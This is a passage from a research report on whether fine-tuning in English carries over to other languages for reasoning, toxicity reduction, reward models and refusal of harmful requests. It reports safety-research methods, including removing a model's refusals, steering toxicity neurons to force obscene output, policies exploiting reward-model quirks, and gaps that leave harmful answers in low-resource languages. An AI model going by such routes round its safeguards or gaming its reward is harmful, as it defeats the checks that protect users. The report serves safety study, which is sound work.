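*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points at which Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, might switch language. The most likely next token was in the wrong language 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. The test used text in non-Latin scripts to provoke the error, and a token in the right language isn't necessarily a sensible next word. Still, the model usually had an alternative in the right language, which suggests a failure of expression.

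In *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), researchers computed a direction for each language and shifted the model's activations towards the one they wanted. This reduced language confusion across 18 languages and largely preserved task performance, so the language of an answer is at least partly separable from what the model is doing. More multilingual pretraining also helps models answer in the correct language. Chirkova and Nikoulina applied the same English tuning to Llama 2 7B and to Tower, a version of it with further pretraining in ten languages. Tower's rating for correct language in French, Portuguese and Russian was 1.89, against 1.71 for Llama 2.

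### Does training to reason carry over?

More recent studies use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, the usual method, the model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the better ones more likely. Because only the final answer has to be right, a model can do well without writing in the language of the question.

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small pretrained model. They trained it on English maths problems and tested it on school maths in ten languages, including English. Average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 62.7% with GRPO, but only to 45.2% with supervised fine-tuning. The gap in transfer ratio varies by language. From English to German, the ratio is 0.79 with GRPO and 0.72 with supervised fine-tuning, while from English to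 Chinese it is 0.85 with GRPO and 0.60 with supervised fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much of this improvement is in reasoning. In Bengali, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 47.5% after GRPO in English. English problems can't have taught the model Bengali, so it must already have been able to read many of the questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) argues that apparent cross-lingual transfer may often be a better fit to the test's format. Results in *GRPO Beyond English* are consistent with this. On easy maths in languages other than the training language, the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 59.9 percentage points. The version that Alibaba had already tuned gained 0.5 points, though it started at about 81% and had less room to improve.

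In Huang and colleagues' study, the Swahili score rose only from 7.3% to 9.5%. The model could work in English and the answer was a number, so trouble expressing the answer in Swahili is an unlikely cause. Most likely the model did not understand the questions well enough, which would be a failure of recognition.

Training on German problems worked better than training on English ones, even for English questions (91.0% against 85.8%). But the model trained on German problems stopped writing its solutions in German. On a second maths test, none of its solutions to German problems were in German. When the researchers also rewarded it for staying in the language of the question, it almost always did so, but its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. This weakens the result as evidence of a shared concept, because a model could succeed by translating the question and solving it in English,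 without any concept of the problem that both languages share.

A second training language can also help here. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 English problems, and average accuracy across eleven languages was 54.2%. Adding Russian translations of the same problems raised it to 57.9%, while adding 1,000 new English problems raised it only to 55.8%. Translations of the same problems also helped more than different problems in the second language. So training on the same problems in two languages seems to help the model beyond the benefit of more practice.

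*GRPO Beyond English*, from August 2026, has the broadest results so far. It covers nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on logic and maths puzzles, in most cases in one language at a time. The table shows average gains when the training also rewarded reasoning in English.

| Test language | Gain from English training (points) | Gain from training in the test language (points) | Transfer ratio, same tasks | Transfer ratio, new tasks |
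|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

In every language, training in English produced more than half the gain that training in that language did, and the share was considerably higher on kinds of puzzle that the training did not include. The puzzles came from templates, so Swahili training may have had an advantage on familiar tasks partly because the model learned the wording of the Swahili templates. However, the gains on new tasks were under 10 points and each setting had only one training run, so small differences between these shares mean little.

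Most of these models reasoned in English whatever the language of the question, so translation could again explain the transfer. But English does not seem essential. When the training instead rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt, average scores in the training language were only 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model. The drop was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

Training in one language can also damage performance in others. The already tuned Qwen3-4B lost an average of 20.7 points on hard maths in languages other than the training language, and 15.7 in the training language. Including English prompts in the training reduced such losses. After training in Swahili or Telugu, the tuned Qwen3 models also did much worse on new tasks with a lot of English content, except when the prompt was in the training language. The models could evidently still do these tasks,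 but no longer did them reliably when prompted in other languages.

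## Does training against toxic text in English clean up other languages?

A model must write something useful in Korean to follow a Korean instruction, but it can stop producing toxic Korean just by writing something else. Training against toxic text therefore depends less on expression than instruction tuning does, and mainly tests recognition and the link.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) measured the transfer and then examined the internals of one model to find its cause. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. Both continuations follow the same prompt, so most of what they share, including the language, should cancel out, much as the harmless prompts cancelled the surface cue in the toy model. This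 leaves mostly the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. That difference includes English swear words, but learning to avoid them would do little to reduce toxicity in Korean.

The test used RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Some are professional translations from English, and the rest are native material written for a particular culture. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt in 17 languages. Perspective API, an automatic scorer from Google, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5, so it is much higher than the share of continuations that are toxic.

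| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Share of word pairs that are distinct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
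| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

These averages cover 17 languages, presumably including English, but including English makes little difference. Even if mGPT had stopped producing toxic English altogether, its average for the other 16 languages would be only 4.1%.

The four larger models improved less, though size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues trained them with a method that adjusts under 2% of the parameters. When they used the same method on the smaller BLOOM model, it also stayed more toxic than after full training.

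A model that wrote gibberish would score as non-toxic, so the other two measures matter. Perplexity, which a separate model calculated, rose by between 13% and 37%. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and a toxic continuation of these is often more predictable. The text also became more repetitive in the Llama models and especially in Aya-23. Neither change is large enough to suggest that the models stopped writing sensible text. The larger BLOOM model's scores on three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese each changed by less than one point.

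Li and colleagues didn't train any model in the other languages, so there is no transfer ratio to show how complete the transfer is. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The results also don't cover low-resource languages, because Perspective API supports only high- and mid-resource ones. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages and in those with complex word forms.

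Relying on one scorer is a further weakness. If the scorer misses insults specific to Korean culture, the model could keep producing them without affecting the results. Other researchers will soon be unable to repeat the measurement, since Perspective API's last day is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### How can the same neurons handle several languages?

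Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in mGPT's MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two lists of numbers. Its key vector k determines which activations the neuron responds to, and its value vector v is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. For an incoming activation x, the layer's output is

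MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Suppose a neuron's key vector gives 3 for an English insult and 2.4 for its Spanish translation. The neuron then adds about 3v for the English insult and 2.4v for the Spanish one. If v raises the probability of toxic words in both languages, the same neuron contributes to toxic text in both.

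To find such neurons, the researchers first trained a linear classifier on English internet comments, which gave them a direction for toxicity. The classifier was right on 94% of the comments held back for testing. Always answering "not toxic" would have been right on about 90%, but the classifier's AUROC of 0.86 on a separate test set shows that it had learned to distinguish toxic comments to some extent. The researchers then took the 100 value vectors closest to this direction and, of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, kept the 36 that belonged to these vectors and were active, on average, while the model continued toxic English prompts.

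The value vectors were multilingual. One promotes words for sex in English, Malay, Russian and Arabic, and another promotes words about fraud and propaganda in several languages. Shared spelling can't explain the connection between the English and Arabic words. The key vectors were multilingual too, because toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons. Li and colleagues call this combination "dual multilinguality". They had selected the neurons using English alone, so the selection didn't guarantee that Korean or Arabic prompts would activate them.

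The researchers could not assign a toxic theme to at least 13 of the 36 neurons, including one that promotes single capital letters. The label "toxic neuron" therefore describes how they found a neuron, and that neuron may also have other functions.

After the English training, the same prompts activated these neurons less on average in every language, though the model could still write toxic text. In terms of the three steps, training in English seems to have weakened a link that several languages share.

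### Do these neurons explain the transfer?

The neurons might have been active during toxic text without causing it, so the researchers changed their activations directly. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, without any training. Raising the activations of four neurons associated with sexual content made the model continue harmless sentence openings with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. This is strong evidence that the same neurons in mGPT influence toxicity in many languages.

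It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by quieting them, because the researchers chose how far to push the activations, and DPO might change them by less. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using the same preference data and four other models. In each model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity direction to their values after DPO and changed nothing else. This would have reproduced the full effect of the training if quieting toxic neurons were the whole explanation, but it reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

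The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Yang and colleagues identified four groups whose shifts reduce toxicity, including neurons that push away from the toxicity direction and become more active. Changing all four groups reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. This is partly a result of how they selected the neurons, because they chose those whose changes reduced toxicity, and these make up more than half of all neurons. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also argues against attributing toxicity to a few isolated neurons. It found toxic directions that work across a model's early, middle and late layers, and describes toxicity as a subspace made up of several such directions.

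Yang and colleagues used only English prompts and did not study mGPT, so their result doesn't contradict dual multilinguality, but it does make the explanation of the transfer less certain. If many neurons shift a little along a toxicity direction, English training will still affect Korean as long as Korean text uses the same direction. Testing this would require measuring the whole model rather than only the 36 neurons.

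*Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for shared features in two other models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 13 languages, it searched for features that were active more often on toxic text than on clean text. The languages shared some of these features, mainly in the middle layers, and European languages shared the most. Features found in English detected toxic text well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

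This tests recognition separately from the other steps, and the result suggests that recognition weakens in languages further from English. The test doesn't show whether the features affect what the model writes. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a core set of neurons selective for aggressive text in all seven languages used to find them, which is relevant to the later question of shared safety neurons.

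### Can one predict where the training will work?

If English training works through shared representations, it should work best in languages that the model already represents much like English. Li and colleagues tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts available in every language and recorded how mGPT represents each one. For a Korean prompt, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar representation was its translation. Random guessing would be right once in 200 tries. They averaged the accuracy over all layers to get one score per language.

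Retrieval accuracy predicted how much the English training would help. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, measured on the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations. The correlation was 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models and 0.78 in Llama 2 7B. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity.

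A neuron's activation depends on k · x, so if a Korean prompt and its English translation have similar activations x, they activate the same neurons to a similar degree. A change that reduces a neuron's activation for one prompt will therefore tend to reduce it for the other.

The retrieval measure doesn't use the results of the training, yet it predicts much of the order of the languages by size of effect, and it could easily have failed to. This is stronger evidence for a shared latent than transfer alone, because success in 17 languages could come from some cue that all of them contain. A rival explanation now has to account for why the effect is larger in some languages than in others, as well as why it occurs at all.

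With about 17 languages, a correlation of 0.73 between retrieval accuracy and transfer is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and the real uncertainty is larger because related languages aren't independent data points. The correlation could also have other explanations, since retrieval accuracy goes together with factors that might help transfer, such as shared vocabulary and the amount of pretraining text. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they are also the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, which suggests that these similarities are not enough when the model has seen little of the language.

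Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same kind of correlation for a different task. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on data in five languages to pick out details from spoken-style commands, such as the time for an alarm. Retrieval accuracy in the middle layers of the original models predicted performance in other languages. The training barely changed average retrieval accuracy (from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama 3), so the shared representations must come from earlier training.

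They then tried to raise alignment directly by alternating training on the task with training that pulled the representations of translated sentences together. Scores in the five languages they aligned with English rose from 51.7 to 55.5 in Llama 3 and from 41.6 to 46.5 in Qwen 2.5. But average retrieval accuracy rose only in Llama 3, from 39.4% to 73.2%. In Qwen 2.5 it stayed at about 21%, so something that this average doesn't capture must have produced the gain. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* found the opposite mismatch in encoders, where retrieval often improved and task accuracy did not. Retrieval accuracy is a good predictor of transfer, but raising it doesn't reliably improve transfer.

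### Does it matter how the model is trained?

Preference tuning shows the model what to avoid as well as what to write. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead used supervised fine-tuning on only 300 non-toxic sentences in one language at a time, for seven languages. They asked the models to complete toxic sentences, and Perspective API again scored the results, this time from 0 to 100.

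For Aya Expanse 8B, the effect varied widely with the training language. Training in Spanish lowered the average toxicity score from 23.1 to 12.6, and training in German lowered it to 13.7, but training in Hindi raised it to 32.6. The paper's text reports a fall of 2.3 points for English, but the detailed results show a rise of 2 points for English and a fall of 2.3 points for Arabic.

English training also raised toxicity slightly in English itself, and Hindi training raised it by 12.7 points in Hindi. Neither produced an improvement that could carry over to other languages, so these results are not evidence of poor transfer. Where training did succeed in its own language, transfer was strong. German training lowered toxicity in Spanish by 17.2 points, compared with 16.2 for Spanish training, a transfer ratio of 1.06.

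The weakness is probably the training data. A few hundred neutral sentences teach a model to write similar sentences, but they don't mark toxicity as something to avoid, whereas DPO's pairs do. Both studies tested Aya-23 8B and BLOOM 7.1B, but they used different prompts and very different amounts of data, so this is only a plausible explanation of why DPO worked across languages and training on neutral sentences often didn't work at all.

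### Can a reward model judge answers in a language it was not trained on?

Preference tuning can also use a separate reward model, which is trained on human ratings to score answers. Like a classifier, it doesn't have to write in the target language. If a reward model trained on English ratings can also score Spanish answers well, what it learned has transferred between languages, even though the model that writes the answers had no English preference training.

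Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, used a reward model from one language to improve a model that writes in another, either through reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and picking the one with the highest score. They tested this on summaries in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. Human judges preferred the improved model's answers to the original model's in up to about 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. For summaries, picking the highest-scoring answer won 58.8% of the time on average across the 30 language pairs, as judged by a larger model. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

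A reward model trained in another language sometimes even beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks, such as giving certain words higher scores, which a model writing in the same language learns to exploit. A model writing in another language rarely produces those words.

The reward models may be applying something cruder than a concept of quality. In conversation tasks, some were less accurate than a rule that looks only at an answer's length. They agreed with this rule on 73% of the examples, compared with the 57% expected from their accuracy alone. A model can judge length in any language without a shared concept. Length probably doesn't fully explain these results, but they are weaker evidence for a shared latent than the toxicity results are. Wu and colleagues also found no feature of the languages, such as grammar or share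 of pretraining text, that predicted which pairs would work well, though they did not test sentence retrieval.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a more direct comparison. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each version. In all four target languages, the English-trained models were more accurate on average than those trained on the target language, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The English-trained models were also more accurate in every safety comparison, though by as little as 0.2 points. The main exception was Chinese chat, where Llama 3.2 3B chose the better answer 54.7% of the time when trained on English, barely above chance, and 68.7% of the time when trained on Chinese.

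English had an advantage here because the other models learned from machine translations. The largest gains were in reasoning, a category that includes program code, and translation may have damaged those examples. The comparison supports using good English data instead of translated data, but it doesn't show that English is better than equally good original Korean ratings.

Tests in more languages do show weaker judgement. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated a standard English test into 23 languages and ran 25 reward models on it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for general-purpose language models acting as judges, and by more than 8% for dedicated reward models and for models trained with DPO. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on safety but only 2 on reasoning.

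Developers have started to rely on this kind of transfer anyway. *CroCo* (2026), for example, uses a single reward model to rank answers in seven European languages for DPO. This is riskier for languages further from English. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages, and improved them by adding a few examples to the prompt. Training on more languages may also help. *mR3* (2025) trained judges on 72 languages, and human raters preferred their written reasoning even in some very low-resource languages that were not in the training data.

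## Does refusal training in one language produce refusals in others?

A model can avoid much toxic text by not using certain words, but many harmful requests contain no offensive words, so the model has to recognise what the user wants in order to refuse them. Krasnodębska and colleagues, whose Latvian result opened this report, ran the most complete test of whether this ability carries over between languages, because they trained a model separately in each of 12 languages.

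They used DPO on the 8B model and Llama 3.1 70B, after outside developers had removed the refusals from each. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 1,400 test questions in each language, 100 for each category of harm. They put all questions of the same category and style, across every language, in either the training data or the test data, which kept close counterparts of the test questions out of the training data.

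### Is English enough?

The table shows average unsafe response rates. The low-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
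| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Original model, refusals intact | – | 10.3% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

English training alone removed 96% of the 8B model's harmful answers and 92% of the 70B model's. It also cut the 8B model's average harmful rate on RTP-LX, the toxicity test from the previous section, from 18.1% to 1.0%.

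Even so, Krasnodębska and colleagues call English-only training insufficient in their abstract. This is fair for the 70B model if the aim is a safe product. After English training, that model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian questions and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. On the project's website, NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, also ties the claim mainly to the 70B model. The 8B results don't support the claim, since the 8B model gave fewer harmful answers after English training than after training in all 12 languages, with a twelfth of the examples.

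Even in Slovenian, the transfer was large. The researchers didn't train the 70B model in Slovenian alone, so there is no true transfer ratio, but the model trained in all 12 languages can serve as a substitute for the Slovenian-only model. English training achieved 74% of the 12-language model's improvement in Slovenian, 82% in Slovak and 93% on average. Some of the shortfall may come from the smaller number of examples rather than the language. A run with 34,668 English examples would separate the two effects. Training in the six high-resource languages lowered the rates to 11.1% in Slovenian and 5.8% in Slovak without any examples in either language.

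### Does it work as well in the other direction?

The single-language runs with the 8B model give true transfer ratios. Between English and Latvian, they are

R(English → Latvian) = (53.89 − 6.16) / (53.89 − 8.07) = 1.04

R(Latvian → English) = (74.71 − 35.00) / (74.71 − 0.94) = 0.54

English training worked slightly better in Latvian than Latvian training did, while Latvian training achieved only about half of the possible improvement in English. English training compares so well in Latvian partly because Latvian training worked poorly even in its own language. It left 8.07% harmful answers, the worst result any language had on its own questions.

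| Language | From English | To English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Italian | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Polish | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Slovak | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Slovenian | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Lithuanian | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Latvian | 1.04 | 0.54 |

The ratio is close to 1 for every language when refusal training transfers from English. When it transfers to English, the ratio ranges from about 1 for French to about 0.5 for Latvian. If English and Latvian shared a single concept of harm, one might expect training to transfer equally well in both directions.

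The toy model shows why this need not be so. After one training step of equal size, the two ratios are

R(A → B) = (h_A · h_B) / (h_B · h_B) and R(B → A) = (h_A · h_B) / (h_A · h_A).

The two ratios have the same numerator, so they differ whenever prompts in one language produce stronger activations than prompts in the other. Suppose an English prompt gives (1.3, 0.85, 0) and a Latvian one gives (1, 0, 0.5). The ratios are 1.3/1.25 = 1.04 from English to Latvian and 1.3/2.41 = 0.54 from Latvian to English, as in the experiment. The English prompt activates the shared concept more strongly, but it also has a large English-only part that Latvian training doesn't affect. Two ratios are easy to match with four free numbers, so the example shows only that lopsided transfer is compatible with a shared concept.

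Multiplying the two ratios cancels the difference in strength. In the toy model, the product is the square of the cosine similarity between the two activations, so it would be 1 if refusal depended only on the shared concept and 0 if the two languages had nothing in common. The product is 0.93 for English and French but 0.56 for English and Latvian, which suggests that refusal in English and Latvian depends partly on a shared variable and partly on things specific to each language. This measure is rough, because real training takes many steps and a harmful rate can't fall below zero. For English and Portuguese the product is 1.01, above the toy model's maximum of 1.

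The weak transfer to English is more likely to come from the 8B model handling Latvian and Lithuanian poorly than from poor Latvian data. Across the other 11 languages, the average ratio was 0.66 after Latvian training and 0.77 after Lithuanian training, compared with 1.01 after English training. A researcher also used machine translation to review 100 training examples per language. The rejected answer, which should be harmful, was dangerous in 93 of the English examples and only 63 of the Latvian ones. But the figure for French was also 63, and French training worked almost perfectly in English.

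Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Some pairs fit this well. For example, 6.1% of answers in Slovak were harmful after Czech training, compared with 25.3% after Italian training. The averages give weaker support. Training in one of the four Slavic languages gave an average ratio of 0.92 both in the other three and in the four Romance languages. Training in a Romance language did slightly better in the other Romance languages (0.94) than in the Slavic ones (0.90). The model's proficiency in each language seems to matter more than whether the two are related.

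### Is the model only switching to English?

After English training, the 8B model answered only 23% of the Slovak questions in Slovak, down from 74%. The researchers don't break down the remaining answers by language, but many were probably in English. An English refusal is weaker evidence of a shared concept than a Slovak one, because the model might switch to English and then apply a refusal rule that works only in English.

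Refusal training without English data can also cause the switch. A model trained on German refusals answered just 17% of the German questions in German, and one trained on every language except English answered 29% of them in German. Many kinds of refusal training seem to make the 8B model less likely to answer in the user's language.

If the switch out of the user's language produced the refusals, training that keeps the model in that language should leave more harmful answers. This happened with Slovak questions. After Italian training, the model answered 79% of them in Slovak and gave harmful answers to 25.3%. After French training, those figures were 8% and 1.9%. Across the 11 other training languages, the two figures correlate at 0.74 for Slovak questions and 0.51 for Latvian ones. But the correlation is only 0.21 for Slovenian and slightly negative for Czech, so the switch doesn't explain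 the transfer in general. The switch also isn't enough to cause refusals, because after Latvian training the model answered only 16% of the Slovak questions in Slovak, yet 18.4% of its answers were harmful.

The 70B model provides better evidence, because it answered in the user's language at least 99% of the time after English training. Its average rate of harmful answers still fell from 67.9% to 5.1%, so most of the transfer does not depend on switching languages. Switching may help explain why the smaller model looks safer in Slovenian, where 2.1% of its answers were harmful, compared with 19.8% for the larger model.

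The 8B model may also have looked safer because it had lost ability. A judge scored its answers to everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the low-resource languages, its average fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English training. A model that can hardly write a polite request in Slovenian is unlikely to give usable harmful advice in that language. The 70B model's score fell less, from 4.15 to 3.48. Scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed in either model, so the training mainly damaged the models' ability to write.

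### Teaching refusal or restoring it?

Meta had already trained both Llama models to refuse, so the new training may only have restored that behaviour. A model may still recognise harmful requests after its refusal direction is removed. English training would then only have to repair the link between recognition and refusal, which could bring refusals back in many languages at once.

The 70B model's training data makes this especially plausible. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and the version without refusals wrote the harmful answers. DPO therefore trained the version without refusals to prefer the ordinary model's answers to its own.

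If training only restored refusals, the rates of harmful answers should return to roughly those of the original model. For the 70B model, they did. English training brought the average to 1.2% in the high-resource languages, against 1.6% originally, and to 9.1% in the low-resource languages, against 4.4%. The 8B model's rates fell well below those of the original, from 34.6% to 6.2% in Latvian and from 33.7% to 2.1% in Slovenian. That looks more like training taught the model new refusals, although the switch to English and the loss of ability could account for some of the drop. The comparison is also imperfect because the 8B starting model, published as NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, differed from the original in more than its refusals. Even before the new training, it answered in the user's language only 91% of the time, while the original almost always did.

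Restoration also presupposes some earlier transfer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, covers eight supported languages and states that Meta did not tune the models for safety in others. The eight include all six high-resource languages in the refusal study but none of the six low-resource ones. Yet the original 70B model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the questions in the low-resource languages. Its refusals in those languages probably came from safety training in other languages.

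Meta's own assessment in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is less optimistic. The paper reports that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer", and that Meta had to collect safety data for each supported language. Some languages benefited from transfer, while others needed more data of their own. The paper gives no figures for these experiments. Meta was also judging whether transfer was enough for a product, and a developer can reasonably call it inadequate even when it removes 90% of the harmful answers.

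### What happens when training starts from a base model?

Starting from a base model, which has had pretraining but no later tuning, should make it easier to tell whether training teaches refusal or restores it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did this with Apertus 8B, a fully open model whose training data outsiders can inspect. They trained it on data covering 44 languages. They replaced the harmful terms in a request with blanks and filled these with either harmful or harmless terms, so the model had to refuse some requests and answer others with nearly the same wording. This should cancel many of the surface cues that would remain if the model were trained only on refusals of harmful questions.

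After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model that started from the base version of Apertus gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of a separate set of harmful requests, averaged over about 60 languages. The rate was 1.4% for the model that started from the tuned version. A model can therefore learn to refuse in many languages without earlier safety tuning.

Sixteen of the 59 test languages were not in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues report separate results for these 16 only for models that developers had already tuned. The base version gave unsafe answers at an average rate of 1.5% across all 59 languages, so its average in the 16 could be at most 1.5 × 59 / 16, or about 5.5%, if it gave no unsafe answers in the others.

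The table below compares the tuned models directly. The last column shows how many harmless requests with similar wording they refused in the 16 new languages.

| Model | Unsafe rate in training languages, before and after | Unsafe rate in new languages, before and after | Harmless requests refused in new languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
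| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.3% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.0% → 6.8% |

Results were nearly as good in the new languages as in those in the training data. Many of the new languages have a close relative there, as Bosnian does in Croatian, but good results didn't require one. Basque and Georgian are unrelated to any of the training languages, and Apertus's unsafe rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian. The results were worst in Zulu, where the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%.

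Of the three models, Apertus provides the strongest evidence of a shared concept, because it refused more harmful requests in the new languages without refusing more harmless ones. Olmo became safer partly by refusing more requests of both kinds. The measured refusal rates for harmless requests are probably somewhat too high for all three models, since human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

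The RefusEU study, by contrast, used no harmless requests in training. It tested general ability with exam questions and everyday tasks, which would not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model from that study on MultiJail and found an average unsafe rate of 0.0% in nine languages other than English. Of those nine, only Italian was among the model's training languages. The rest included Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. This result is limited evidence of transfer, because the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B already had an unsafe rate of just 3.3%, and a model that refused every request would also score 0.0%.

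None of these experiments isolates transfer from a single language in a base model, because the researchers always trained on 44 languages together. A model can evidently also learn to refuse before the stage developers call safety tuning. The base version of Apertus 1.5, a later release, refused about 34% of harmless requests in languages other than English, though many of its replies were impossible to score.

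### Where English training worked less well

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared safety fine-tuning in English alone with fine-tuning in both English and Italian, using small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. This contrasts sharply with the RefusEU study's English-to-Italian ratio of 1.03.

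Part of the reason may be that Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. Toxicity training showed a similar contrast between the two methods. The models also still had their original safety training, so they had less room to improve than models with their refusals removed. Training in both languages repeatedly did worse than the other methods they tried, so a lack of Italian data can't be the whole explanation. Instructions in the prompt generally worked better.

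Models that reason before they answer may face a further obstacle. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests, but does not prove, that English-only safety training teaches these models to reason about safety in English, but they then have to do so in the language of the prompt. If this is right, a model could recognise a harmful request in another language and still fail to refuse it, because the reasoning that leads to a refusal is tied to English. Translating the reasoning in the training examples would then close the gap.

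English-only training can work better when it targets parts of the model that process several languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) applied this training to three models that process both images and text, updating only a small set of neurons identified as shared across languages and types of input. The models became safer in four languages outside the training data and largely kept their general abilities. Only these neurons changed, so the improvement in the other languages must have come through them.

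## Do misalignment, new facts and deletions carry over too?

If refusal training carries over because languages share a concept of harm, training that makes a model harmful should carry over too. A new fact about an obscure person might not, because the model has no existing representation of that person for the languages to share. Comparing these kinds of training therefore tests the explanation, if the experiments are similar enough.

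### Does misbehaviour learned in English appear in other languages?

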